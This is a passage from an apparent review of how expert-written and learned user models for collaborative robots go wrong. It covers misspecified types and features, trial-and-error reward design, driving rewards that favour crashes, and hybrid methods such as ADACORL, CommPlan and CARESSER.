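People can also read handwritten models to find the cause of a mistake. In the COACH and SNAP projects, designers traced unnecessary prompts to a single assumption or cost in the model. But COACH's designers did so only after residents had received the prompts, so people who can read a model may still not foresee what a robot will do with it. None of the studies described here measured how long engineers took to find faults in both handwritten and learned models.

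A learned model can also be readable if an expert chose its features, which is how Abbeel and Ng could spot the odd weight on collisions. A neural network has no list of features to check. *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025) finds that older methods are generally less accurate than deep learning but easier to explain.

An expert can also write a rule for a danger that nobody has recorded. If a dangerous event happens once in 10,000 encounters, 1,000 recorded encounters have about a 10% chance of including one, and staging one to record it could injure someone. This argument assumes that the expert thinks of the danger. The stopped cars in Sun and colleagues' data support it, as do Jiang and colleagues' rule-based motorway drivers, which crashed far less often than the networks.

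## What do expert-built models get wrong?

An expert who writes a user model can divide people into the wrong types, leave out a feature that people care about, or assume the wrong rule for how people decide. These are all cases of *misspecification*, a wrong assumption that no choice of parameter values can correct. The expert can also tune the parameters to suit only one planning program, an error that better values would fix. Misspecified models sometimes still lead to good plans, as with several of the altered drivers in the merge task, but this is partly luck.

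Much of the evidence comes from experiments in which an algorithm learned a reward within a structure an expert had chosen, because these experiments can isolate one wrong assumption at a time.

### People who fit none of the types

The probabilities a robot assigns to the user types on an expert's list always add up to 1, so the robot still classifies a person who fits none of the types as one of them.

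Suppose, with invented numbers, that the drilling robot meets a person who steps back from the bench 60% of the time and wants drilling to start after the second screw. The expert's list has only "efficient" people, who step back 80% of the time, and "safe" people, who step back 20% of the time. Each step back multiplies the odds of "efficient" against "safe" by four, and each failure to step back divides them by four. If the two types start out equally likely, the odds after 12 steps back in 20 observations are 4⁴, or 256 to 1. The robot therefore gives "efficient" a probability of 0.996 and drills the first screw too early. If the list had included the missing type, with all three types equally likely at the start, the same observations would have given that type a probability of 0.89.

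Watching for longer usually makes the robot more confident in the wrong answer. An engineer can't detect the error from the robot's belief alone, because the belief only shows how likely each listed type is relative to the others. The engineer would have to check separately whether any of those types could plausibly produce 12 steps back in 20.

None of the experiments described so far tested this error by itself. The box-refinishing study came closest, but its rewards changed along with the types.

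### A feature that nobody wrote down

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot arm that carries a cup and learns from being pushed. Suppose the robot's list of features includes the cup's height above the table but not its angle. A person who twists the arm to keep the cup upright will also raise or lower it slightly. An ordinary learning algorithm treats this as a correction to the cup's height and changes the height, even though it was already right.

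The researchers' remedy is to estimate how well the known features explain each push:

β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here u is the person's push, u* is the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount, and k and λ are constants. Suppose the push has a strength of 10. If a push of 9 would have changed the height as much, the difference in the formula is 100 − 81 = 19. If a push of 2 would have been enough, most of the person's push must have been for something the robot does not measure. The difference is then 96, and β̂ is about five times smaller.

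The robot converts β̂ into a probability p that a known feature explains the push, and scales its learning accordingly:

θ′ = θ − α · p · (Φ_D − Φ_R)

The weights θ describe a cost, which is a negative reward. Φ_R lists the features of the robot's planned path, Φ_D lists those of the path after the push, and α sets the step size. The robot updates its weights as usual when p is 1 and not at all when p is 0.

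Twelve people tried this method and the ordinary one on four tasks. When the robot lacked the relevant feature, its movements were significantly closer to the intended ones with the new method (p = 0.001). When it had the feature, the two methods did about equally well. Participants also noticed less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). As in the CRED study, the experimenters told participants what to teach, so they weren't expressing their own preferences.

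The method stops the robot from learning the wrong lesson, but somebody still has to add the missing feature before the robot can learn to keep the cup upright. Detection can also fail when a known feature happens to change along with the missing one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup away from their bodies, a distance the robot did not measure. Some of their movements also kept the cup away from a laptop, a distance the robot did measure, and from those movements it inferred with high confidence that the laptop was what mattered.

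A badly defined feature can cause the opposite mistake. The robot added up the cup's height over the whole path, so the ideal motion was to lower it to the table immediately and slide it along. Most people lowered it gradually, so the robot interpreted a single demonstration as noise even though it had the right feature. With all 12 demonstrations, it worked out what they wanted. Bobu and colleagues also point out that their method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong assumption about how people choose their actions.

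### A wrong rule for how people decide

A robot that infers people's preferences from their actions needs a rule connecting the two. The usual choice is *noisy rationality*, which assumes that people choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to its value, so they take better actions more often. This works badly for someone who looks only a few steps ahead. Such a person may go to a small reward nearby because they haven't considered a large one further off, and the robot will infer that they value the two about equally. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), the inferred rewards were far less accurate when the robot applied noisy rationality to everyone than when it modeled their irrationality correctly.

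No expert has a perfect rule, and even a slightly wrong one can lead to a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this for actions that vary continuously in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measure the error in the rule by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. However small a limit one sets on this divergence, there is a possible person within that limit for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible.

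In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. A hidden preference θ near 0 favours low numbers, and a θ near 1 favours high ones. The person picks 1, so the robot infers that θ is near 1. But suppose people with θ near 0 also enormously overvalue a tiny range of numbers around 1. Picking 1 is then evidence of a θ near 0, so the robot infers the opposite of the true preference. Narrowing that range brings the robot's assumed rule for how people choose arbitrarily close to the true rule, but the robot still makes the same mistake.

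Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide with exactly the actions that the robot observed. They also give a condition that rules it out, called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising θ has made an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. If both the true and the assumed rule satisfy this condition, then

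E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(π* ‖ π̃)]

The left side is the average squared distance between the inferred weights θ̃ and the true weights θ*. The right side contains the average divergence between the person's real behaviour π* and the assumed behaviour π̃, over the situations the person faces. The constant c is larger when behaviour depends more sharply on what the person wants. If c is 2 and the divergence is 0.01, the typical error is at most 0.1. Halving that limit requires cutting the divergence to a quarter.

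The condition can fail in simple settings. Hong and colleagues describe a nine-square grid where going up is the best move only when θ is below 4 or above 6. The proof also assumes that only one reward fits the behaviour, which is often untrue.

Even where the theorem applies, its limit may be too loose to use. For people who undervalue the future, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most

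2|A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ̃ and γ* are the assumed and true discount factors. One of their test problems had five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98. If the person's true discount were 0.9, the formula would give 1,200. The reward that the robot had to infer lay between 1 and 4, so it could not have been wrong by more than 3 anyway. And strictly, a better rule lowers the limit on the error, which does not guarantee that the error itself falls.

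The experiments are more reassuring than the formula, since small errors in the rule never produced large errors in the inferred reward across several simulated biases. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad, and had an algorithm infer the pad's position from their flying. People tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways, so assuming a near-perfect pilot gave poor estimates. The estimates improved steadily as the researchers mixed more of the human behaviour into the assumed rule. They modelled that behaviour with a network trained to imitate all ten players together, which may have hidden differences between individuals.

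### People who misjudge the robot

A person can choose sensibly and still mislead a robot if they are wrong about what it can do. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, simulated a person who rates a robot's moves on a grid. The person wants the robot to reach one corner and avoid another, but confuses its "up" and "down" commands. If the good corner is at the top, the person rates "down" highly, expecting it to move the robot up. An algorithm that assumes the person understands the commands treats these ratings as approval for moving towards the bottom. Two such algorithms learned close to the opposite of what the person wanted.

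Gong and Zhang's method estimates the person's beliefs about the robot together with their preferences. The rewards it estimated were at a distance of 12.2 from the true rewards, compared with 23.3 and 26.7 for the other two methods.

They then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee in the rain. It can carry an umbrella to stay dry, but may then spill the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and the other a wheeled one, and after exclusions each group had 12 people. Before seeing the robot at work, they answered two questions on five-point scales:

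| Average answer | Wheeled robot | Humanoid robot |
|---|---|---|
| How likely is it to spill the coffee while using an umbrella? | 2.92 | 3.58 |
| How much do you care about it getting wet? | 2.83 | 3.67 |

People thought the humanoid was more likely to spill than the wheeled robot, but the researchers had made it less likely to. Someone who wants the humanoid to stay dry may still give an umbrella a low rating because they expect it to cause a spill. If the robot's model treats the umbrella as fairly safe, the robot will infer from the low rating that the person doesn't mind it getting wet. When Gong and Zhang left out the estimate of people's beliefs, their algorithm inferred that people cared more about keeping the wheeled robot dry, although people had said they cared more about the humanoid. With the estimate included, the algorithm's result matched their answers.

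The groups were small and both differences were only moderately significant (p = 0.047 and p = 0.027), so the study is better evidence that such reversals can happen than of how often they do. Estimating beliefs as well as preferences also means that more combinations of the two can fit the same ratings. Gong and Zhang accept that this worsens the old problem of many rewards fitting one behaviour, and they rely on prior assumptions about which beliefs and rewards are likely.

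### A human policy that depends on the robot's

To model how a person will act, an expert has to imagine what the robot will be doing, but the planner is supposed to compute the robot's behaviour from that model. *Robust Robot Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration* (You et al., 2023) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

In the drilling example, efficient people step back with probability 0.8 because they expect the robot to drill. Suppose the planner produces a cautious robot that seldom drills early. Efficient people will learn that stepping back achieves nothing and stay at the bench instead. The robot will then take this as a sign that they are "safe" and drill even less.

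You and colleagues note that learning does not avoid the problem, since people recorded with an unhelpful robot never show how they would work with a helpful one. Their own solution has three steps:

1. Pretend that the person controls both partners and sees what both see, and compute the value Q of each pair of actions.
2. Turn these values into probabilities proportional to e^(Q/T), and keep only the person's half of each pair. A higher T makes the person more erratic.
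3. Do this for each goal the person might have, then plan the robot's behaviour against the whole mixture.

They tested it on a simulated repair job where a person and a robot have to mend two devices together, and the robot doesn't know which one the person wants to mend first. With simulated partners, the robot succeeded when the model of the person was large enough. With T at 0.3 and up to 100 internal states for each goal, the models covered 22 and 18 steps of behaviour. With up to 50 states, one model covered only 13 of the 15 steps the job needed. More erratic people required larger models, because the models had to follow up more of their possible actions.

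The method removes the need to guess the robot's behaviour in advance, but instead assumes that people act as if they had worked out a good joint plan. The simulated partners came from the same procedure as the robot's model of them, so the robot's success with them is no evidence that the assumption holds for real people. You and colleagues also had real people do the simulated job, which tests the assumption more fairly.

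### Numbers tuned to one planner

The expert in the box study adjusted the rewards until the robot's behaviour looked satisfactory. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) found in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that this is the normal way to write a reward function. They surveyed 24 practitioners of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns a policy by trying actions and collecting rewards, and 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error.

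They then gave 30 people with research experience or advanced training in the field an hour to design a reward for a simple game. A simulated creature moves around a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The goal is to keep it from being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 at each step. Participants set the reward by choosing four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct.

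Only 47% of participants chose rewards that made the best policy correct wherever the food and water were. One participant gave a reward of −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty, 0.5 for being only one of the two, and 1 for being neither. These rewards worked when the food and water were close together, but when they were nine steps apart, the best policy was to stay at the water and go hungry.

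A rough calculation shows why. The creature earns 0.5 per step by staying at the water. If it walks to the food, it has only a 39% chance (0.9⁹) of arriving without becoming thirsty. It can then eat for about ten steps, gaining an extra 0.5 on each, but it loses 0.55 on each of the nine thirsty steps back. A successful trip therefore roughly breaks even, and an unsuccessful one leaves the creature worse off than if it had stayed at the water.

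Booth and colleagues trace such mistakes to ranking situations from best to worst, which 83% of participants did. A planner or learning algorithm instead adds up rewards over time, so a mildly good situation that lasts can be worth more than a very good one that is hard to reach. Only 30% of participants mentioned this.

Many participants also kept adjusting a reward that was already good enough. Twenty-two tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 had discarded another reward that did much better with at least one of three standard learning algorithms. With the same algorithm, one person's discarded reward scored 138,092 and their submitted reward scored 1,031. Booth and colleagues call this *overfitting*, meaning that people had tuned the reward to the algorithm and settings they were using. However, the researchers did not check whether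 the submitted rewards did better with the participants' own settings, so some people may simply have chosen badly.

A separate experiment without participants gives stronger evidence. Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 reward functions by how well a learning algorithm performed with each, then changed the algorithm's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. One reward function scored 232,055 with one algorithm and 107 with another.

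These figures probably overstate the problem for the user models in this field. A planner such as SARSOP computes a policy from a model instead of discovering the rewards by trial and error, so it matters less whether a reward is easy to learn from. But its results still depend on the discount factor and on approximations. For example, the SNAP handwashing model gave an unnecessary prompt because two values were nearly equal, and another approximate planner could well have ranked them the other way. The habit of ranking situations would do as much harm with a planner as with a learning algorithm.

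Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one to define the task and one to help the algorithm learn. The designer can then adjust the second while keeping the first fixed.

### Rewards that favour a crash

Published work contains similar mistakes. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 papers on training simulated cars with handwritten rewards. Like the reward in a user model, these rewards state what people want from a machine, though they are not user models themselves.

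In at least 13 of the papers, the reward depended on behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane, and not just on results. But a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian. One group reported that its simulated racing car failed to find the best line because its reward encouraged it to keep returning to the centre of the track.

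Knox and colleagues also compared the total reward for staying parked with the total for driving halfway and crashing. Seven of the nine reward functions that allowed the calculation gave the crash the higher score.

Scoring a crash below staying parked is not enough, because the reward also determines how much risk is acceptable. If p is the chance of completing a trip, driving and staying parked are equally good when

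G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash)

where G is the total reward. Suppose that a one-kilometre trip earns 10 points for progress, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 5 points minus a penalty. With a penalty of 3, the crash scores 2 and beats staying parked. With a penalty of 105, the crash scores −100 and p is 10/11. The reward then favours driving as long as the car completes more than ten trips per crash, or travels more than about 10.5 kilometres between crashes. Demanding 100,000 kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million points, a number that few people would think of writing down.

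None of the nine functions required driving safer than Knox and colleagues' rough estimate for a drunk US driver aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have been acceptable. One of the nine was for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply. A designer might object that a car learning with a huge crash penalty may never move. Knox and colleagues suggest raising the penalty gradually during training. The objection is weaker for a robot that plans from a model, since it doesn't have to crash to learn.

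Researchers described how they had designed the rewards in eight of the papers, and they had used trial and error for all eight. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still found that driving rewards took too little account of context, and called for a framework to validate them.

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, one of which is to compare two outcomes when one is obviously better. This check would be easy to apply to a user model. For the drilling robot, an engineer could check whether drilling early with a safe person earns more or less total reward than waiting until all three screws are in place. The check catches gross errors before anyone interacts with the robot, but only in the situations the engineer thinks of comparing.

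### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse reward design*, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats an expert's written reward as only a clue to the intended one. The method assumes that the written reward leads to good behaviour in the situations the expert had in mind. It then assigns a probability to every reward that would make that behaviour good.

An expert who has tested the robot on only one panel might penalise early drilling for safe people. On that panel, the penalty would work equally well whether safe people want to check the alignment of the screws or dislike having a drill near their hands. With two panels, an ordinary planner would apply the penalty as written. A robot using inverse reward design would remain unsure which reason was right, and could wait or ask before drilling the finished panel.

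Booth and colleagues see their results as support for inverse reward design, since many of their participants' rewards worked in some layouts and not in others. But five of the 30 participants submitted rewards that failed even in the easier layouts. For these participants the method's starting assumption is false, and it would treat a mistake as evidence of what they wanted. Bobu and colleagues point out that the robot must also be able to represent the intended reward. If the expert never listed the angle of the cup as a feature, inverse reward design will include many possible weights for the cup's height but none for keeping it upright.

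## Can expert knowledge and data be combined, and can a language model supply either?

An expert who can't predict what a person will do in every situation may still be sure of a few facts. For example, somebody who has just taken bread from a cabinet will carry it to a work surface, and making a sandwich takes longer than a second. *Semi-Supervised Learning of Decision-Making Models for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2019) describes ADACORL, a system that uses a short list of such facts, called a *partial specification*. An algorithm learns the rest of the person's behaviour from recordings, and its model must be consistent with these facts.

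The researchers tested ADACORL on two tasks in which a person makes sandwiches in a kitchen with three cabinets and two cooking areas. In the handover task, the robot has to deliver a missing ingredient three times, each time to the right cooking area while the person is there. In the shared workspace task, the robot pours four drinks on the table where the person is working. It should finish quickly but keep its distance from the person, and it stops automatically if it comes within ten centimetres of them.

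In both tasks the hidden variable is the person's *subgoal*, the cabinet or cooking area they are heading for or using. Unlike a person's type in the drilling task, which stayed the same throughout the job, a subgoal keeps changing, so the model has to predict which one comes next as well as how the person moves towards it. If the model learns this from fully labelled recordings, somebody has to note the subgoal at every 0.3-second time step, which means 200 labels for a one-minute recording.

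### Four kinds of fact

ADACORL accepts four kinds of statement about how the hidden variable changes. The examples here are illustrations.

| What the expert states | Example |
|---|---|
| Some subgoals cannot follow a given subgoal | Nobody goes straight from one cabinet to another |
| Two subgoals are equally likely to come next | After a cabinet, people choose either cooking area equally often |
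| The person spends a minimum time at a subgoal | Making a sandwich takes at least ten time steps |
| Only certain features affect the change of subgoal | The next subgoal depends on the last one, not on where the person's hand is |

The algorithm starts by guessing the missing subgoals at random. It estimates the model's probabilities from the guesses and the available labels, uses these probabilities to guess the subgoals again, and repeats. This procedure, called *Gibbs sampling*, resembles the clustering method for the drilling task, except that it draws each guess at random using these probabilities instead of choosing the most probable answer.

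Gibbs sampling can't take the expert's facts into account, so its result is only the starting point for *constrained variational inference*. Variational inference approximates a complicated probability distribution by searching a simpler family for the closest match. In ADACORL, each member of that family is in effect a list of adjustable counts. If λ_j is the count for subgoal j, the expected probability that j comes next is

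λ_j / Σ_k λ_k

The algorithm chooses the counts that best explain the recordings, but the constraints limit it to counts that agree with the expert. For example, if the expert says that j and k are equally likely, λ_j must equal λ_k.

Suppose a person leaves a cabinet for the left cooking area in three recordings, and nobody goes to the right one in any recording. Adding one to every count gives the left area a probability of 4/7 and the right area and the other two cabinets 1/7 each. A robot with this model would be slow to recognise a person walking to the right. If the expert says that nobody goes from cabinet to cabinet and that both areas are equally likely, each area gets a probability of 1/2.

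A minimum time at a subgoal is harder to express, because this kind of model does not track how long the person has been there. If the person stays for another step with probability q, the average stay is 1/(1 − q) steps. Setting q to 0.9 gives an average of ten steps, but in the model one stay in ten still ends after a single step.

### Ten facts or 2,400 labels

For the simulations, Unhelkar and colleagues used 16 recordings of a simulated person for each task. One learned model had labels for all 16, about 3,200 labels. The hybrid models had labels for four recordings, about 800, and roughly ten facts from the expert. Hybrid A used the first three kinds of fact in the table, and hybrid B also used the fourth. Another model had the same 800 labels but no facts. Rewards are negative because delay carries a penalty, so a number closer to zero is better.

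| Model | Shared workspace: average reward | Handover: average reward | Handovers completed, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | −213.8 | −163.8 | 2.0 |
| Learned, 3,200 labels | −223.6 | −174.1 | 1.4 |
| Learned, 800 labels | −252.4 | −173.9 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid A | −184.5 | −174.4 | 1.5 |
| Hybrid B | −208.9 | −168.4 | 1.7 |

In the shared workspace, adding about ten facts to the 800 labels raised the average reward by 68 points, while adding 2,400 more labels raised it by 29. The facts also cut the robot's time in a safety stop from 3.5 steps, about a second, to almost nothing.

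The handover results are less clear. According to the paper's text, both hybrids earned more than the model without facts in both tasks, but hybrid A actually earned slightly less in the handover task. Only hybrid B, which also specified which features mattered, did noticeably better than that model. Half of the test runs in this task contained subgoal sequences missing from the training data, and Unhelkar and colleagues suggest that the fully labelled model had overfitted to the sequences it had seen.

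The size of these differences is hard to judge because the paper doesn't define the ± figure it gives for each average. In the shared workspace, this figure is 22.2 for the handcrafted model and 23.1 for hybrid A. If these are standard errors, hybrid A's lead of 29 points is smaller than the standard error of the difference, √(22.2² + 23.1²) = 32. If they are standard deviations across the 32 simulated trials, the lead is about five times the standard error of the difference.

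Unhelkar and colleagues copied the handcrafted model from the program that simulated the person, so it was more accurate than any model an independent expert could expect to build. The only difference was that it didn't track how long the person had been at a subgoal, which may be why it didn't perform best on both tasks.

The hybrids had a similar advantage, since the same researchers stated the facts and wrote the simulated person. But if an expert rules out moves between cabinets and a real person makes them, no number of recordings will correct the model. This is also misspecification, although a short list of facts gives an expert fewer chances to be wrong than a complete model does.

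The method also saved few labels in absolute terms. At 0.3 seconds a step, 3,200 labels cover 16 minutes of recording and 800 cover four minutes. The method would save more effort on a task that needed hours of recordings, as long as the list of facts stayed short.

### The same models with nine people

Nine people then did the handover task with a real robot arm, trying each of three models twice. The researchers trained the fully labelled model and hybrid B on recordings of three other people, and gave the hybrid only a quarter of the labels. The handcrafted model was still the one copied from the simulated person.

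| Model | Average handovers, simulation | Average handovers, nine people |
|---|---|---|
| Handcrafted | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Learned, all labels | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hybrid B | 1.7 | 2.9 |

The three models differed significantly (p < 0.01), but the paper reports no pairwise tests. The hybrid model's lead over the fully labelled model is more convincing than its lead over the handcrafted one, because it was twice as large and the hybrid and fully labelled models learned from the same recordings.

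The comparison with the handcrafted model was less fair, because the hybrid learned from real people while the handcrafted model described a simulated person the researchers had invented. In the box-refinishing study, the expert watched real demonstrations before writing anything. An expert who had watched the three people in the kitchen might have written a better model.

### Writing by hand what nobody can record

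To learn from data how people react when a robot speaks, researchers need recordings of a robot that already decides when to speak. If it decides badly, people may stop trusting it. *Decision-Making for Bidirectional Communication in Sequential Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Unhelkar, Li and Shah, 2020) addresses this problem by dividing the user model in two. Its system, CommPlan, learns from data how people behave when the robot is silent, and an expert writes the part that describes how they respond when it speaks.

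They tested it on a kitchen task in which a person makes four sandwiches and a robot fills four cups with juice. The two can't work at the same place at the same time. The robot can say where it is going, ask where the person is going, or ask the person to make the next sandwich at a particular place.

| Part of the user model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Where the person goes next, and how, when the robot is silent | Learned from 12 labelled recordings of three people |
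| Whether the person follows a request, or avoids a place the robot has announced | Set by hand |
| Whether the person answers a question | Set by hand: 0.9 |
| Whether the answer that the robot hears is correct | Set by hand: 0.9 |
| Whether the person volunteers their plan at a given step | Set by hand: 0.01 |
| How much an interruption costs | Set by hand |

The cost of a message depends on t, the number of seconds since the robot last spoke:

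cost = ρ_a · ρ_b^(1 − t/h)

The researchers set ρ_a to 1, ρ_b to 15 and h to 3 seconds. The penalty for speaking again is therefore 15 with no delay, 3.9 after 1.5 seconds, and 1 after 3 seconds or more. The planner compares this penalty with the time the message is likely to save.

Fifteen people worked with three versions of the robot. One never spoke, and one used CommPlan. The third followed handwritten rules, such as asking a question whenever every subgoal had a probability below 0.35.

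| | Silent | Handwritten rules | CommPlan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | −292.2 | −312.2 | −236.4 |
| Average time, in seconds | 95.4 | 98.7 | 88.4 |
| Average messages from the robot | 0 | 4.4 | 5.4 |

CommPlan earned significantly more reward than the silent version (p < 0.05) and the rule-based version (p < 0.01). The three versions did not differ significantly in time (p = 0.11) or in participants' opinions of them.

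This study compared two ways of deciding when to speak. It did not test a handcrafted user model against a learned one, because all three versions used the same learned model of how people move. CommPlan used more handwritten numbers about people than the rules did. The result suggests that rough guesses can be useful when a planner weighs them against each other. Unhelkar and colleagues chose the response probabilities by judgement and used the same ones for everybody. The robot sometimes repeated itself, and they found that the costs were harder to set the more things the robot could say.

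### Treating the expert's numbers as a first guess

ADACORL's facts and CommPlan's handwritten probabilities stay fixed whatever the robot later observes. An expert can instead give a starting estimate, or *prior*, that data can override. *A Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Approach for Customizing Human-Robot Interfaces* (Atrash and Pineau, 2009) applied this idea to a robotic wheelchair that takes spoken commands. The wheelchair often misrecognizes speech, so it must decide whether to act, ask the person to repeat the command, or ask a more specific question. Its reward function determines how readily it asks.

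For each action in each state, the program stores two positive numbers, α₁ and α₀. The expected reward is α₁/(α₁ + α₀), which lies between 0 and 1, and the sum α₁ + α₀ determines how hard it is to change. Learning then works as follows:

1. Draw 20 possible reward functions from the stored numbers and compute a policy for each.
2. Ask the user, or a human operator, which action the wheelchair should take now.
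3. For every reward function whose policy would have chosen that action, add λ · b(s) · p to α₁ and λ · b(s) · (1 − p) to α₀. Here p is the reward that this function assigns, b(s) is the probability that the wheelchair is in state s, and λ sets the speed of learning.
4. From time to time, discard the least likely reward functions and draw new ones.

The expert has to choose both an estimate and how much confidence to place in it. An expert who thinks that asking for a repeat deserves a reward of 0.8 could enter α₁ = 4 and α₀ = 1, or, with more confidence, α₁ = 40 and α₀ = 10. If ten full updates then indicate a reward of 0.3, they add 3 to α₁ and 7 to α₀. The estimate falls to 7/15, or 0.47, with the less confident prior, but only to 43/60, or 0.72, with the more confident one. An overconfident prior can therefore delay learning for a long time, though enough data will correct it.

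Atrash and Pineau used 263 spoken commands from seven people. Because they had so few data, they had the program learn only the penalties for asking three kinds of question. They made the prior by adding random noise to the correct reward function, the one the program was meant to find, so no expert supplied the starting estimate. They also used the correct function to generate the answers in step 2. The learned policies came to agree more often with the correct one, but the published chart goes no higher than 160 matches in 1,000 decisions. The experiment shows that the updating works, but it doesn't show whether an expert's estimate would speed it up.

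*Residual Reward Models* (2025) also combines prior knowledge with human judgements, in this case choices between two recordings of a robot. The five volunteers in its study could see each recording's score under the true reward function, as a guide for close calls. In some comparisons, most of them still preferred the lower-scoring recording because the movement in the other looked clumsy or indirect. A designer who checks a reward function only against its own scores would not discover these preferences.

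### A therapist's knowledge and a therapist's example

A therapist can provide expert knowledge by describing a patient and data by working with them. In *Introducing CARESSER* (2022), Andriella and colleagues used both sources to prepare a robot that helps people with mild dementia or mild cognitive impairment do a memory exercise. The patient must pick five numbered tokens from a board of 15 and put them in order. The robot chooses among seven levels of help, from telling the patient it is their turn to offering them the correct token.

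Before starting sessions with each patient, the therapist scored statements about them from 0 to 5, including one on how likely they were to choose correctly on the first attempt. The software divides each score by five to get a probability, so a score of 1 becomes 0.2. The therapist then ran six sessions with the patient while an experimenter labelled each piece of help the therapist gave.

The scores and recordings together determine a model of the patient and a model of the therapist. A simulator runs the two models against each other to produce many artificial sessions. Inverse reinforcement learning then infers a reward function from these sessions. The scores matter most for situations that didn't occur in the real sessions. The simulator can't add information about the patient that the scores and recordings lack, so a wrong score for one of those situations would carry over into the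 robot's behaviour.

After each session with the robot, the software updates every probability in both models:

new probability = 0.4 × old probability + 0.6 × probability observed in the latest session

With these weights, the starting estimate counts for 16% after two sessions and about 1% after five. The therapist's influence may last longer indirectly, because his estimates shaped what the robot did in its first session. The latest session has a weight of 0.6 but contains only around ten attempts by the patient, so one bad session can change the model considerably.

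Twenty-two patients completed six sessions with the therapist and, a week later, six with the robot. The therapist watched the robot and rated its choices of help. His average rating rose from 3.5 out of 5 in the first session to 4.8 in the last. Patients needed an average of 9.4 attempts with the robot and 11.6 with the therapist. With the robot, their performance varied less from session to session, but they found the exercise more mentally demanding.

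These results are encouraging, but they have several possible explanations. The patients always worked with the therapist first, so practice may have helped them later, although Andriella and colleagues consider this unlikely in people with memory problems. The study's only therapist supplied the knowledge and the demonstrations and then rated the robot, knowing which session he was rating. No version of the robot kept its original policy for all six sessions, so his ratings could have risen partly because he was getting used to the robot.

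The study also had no version that used only the questionnaire or only the demonstrations, so it can't show whether combining them helped. ADACORL's simulations included a version without the expert's facts, so they are better evidence on this question, even though no patients took part.

Andriella and colleagues also report that the simulator's predictions did not differ significantly from patients' performance with the robot (p = 0.17), but this does not show that the two match. The simulator predicted 10.7 attempts, which is closer to the 11.6 that patients needed with the therapist than to the 9.4 they needed with the robot.

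The questionnaire also has to be filled in for every patient, so Andriella and colleagues suggest saving time by starting from typical patient profiles. This would reintroduce human types, with the therapist choosing the type instead of the robot inferring it. A follow-up, *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (2024), separates learning which help to give from giving it.

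### A language model in the expert's place

Language models learn from large amounts of text about how people behave, so a developer might use one for some of the expert's work. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues had a language model write reward functions as code, and they call this "human-level reward design" in their title. More recent projects train models that score a robot's behaviour directly. *Robometer* (2026) develops a general-purpose scorer by comparing trajectories, and *TrustRoboReward* (2026) edits such scores so that they follow an order of preference.

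Writing a reward for a robot skill differs from describing a user in how the result can be checked. An engineer can test a reward for turning a pen by training the robot hand and seeing whether the pen turns. But if the reward is meant to capture how much a particular worker dislikes early drilling, only that worker can say whether it is right.

In *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026), 24 people looked at images and described in their own words how they wanted a robot to balance the length of its route, its speed, and its distance from people and obstacles. Two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral-Large-2.1, turned these descriptions into rules and then into a *preference vector*, a list of weights for the planner. The participants judged the rules and the explanations that came with them.

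The robot did not act on these vectors during the user study, so participants judged only what the language models wrote. The researchers tested the robot's behaviour separately. An explanation can be good even when the weight behind it is bad. For example, a person might ask the robot to keep well away from people even if it takes longer. If an extra metre of clearance is weighted the same as two metres of route, the robot will accept a two-metre detour to gain it, and if it is weighted the same as ten, the robot will accept a ten-metre detour. The same explanation fits both weights, so the person would notice the difference only when the robot moved.

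Both language models date from 2024, so newer ones may produce better rules, but people would still need to see the resulting behaviour. A sentence such as "keep well away" doesn't contain the number the planner needs.

*Masked IRL* gets such numbers from demonstrations and uses the language model only to pick out what matters. In its simulations, people could care about five features, including a robot arm's distance from a laptop and the angle of a mug. There were 242 simulated preferences, which is the number of combinations if each feature can count for, against or not at all, excluding the case where none matters (3⁵ − 1). Giving the instruction directly to the reward model was not enough, because that model tended to pick up accidental patterns in the data. Because the people were simulated, their preferences always fitted the five features. A real person who cared about a sixth would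 cause the problem Bobu and colleagues found with the tilted cup.

### A language model in the person's place

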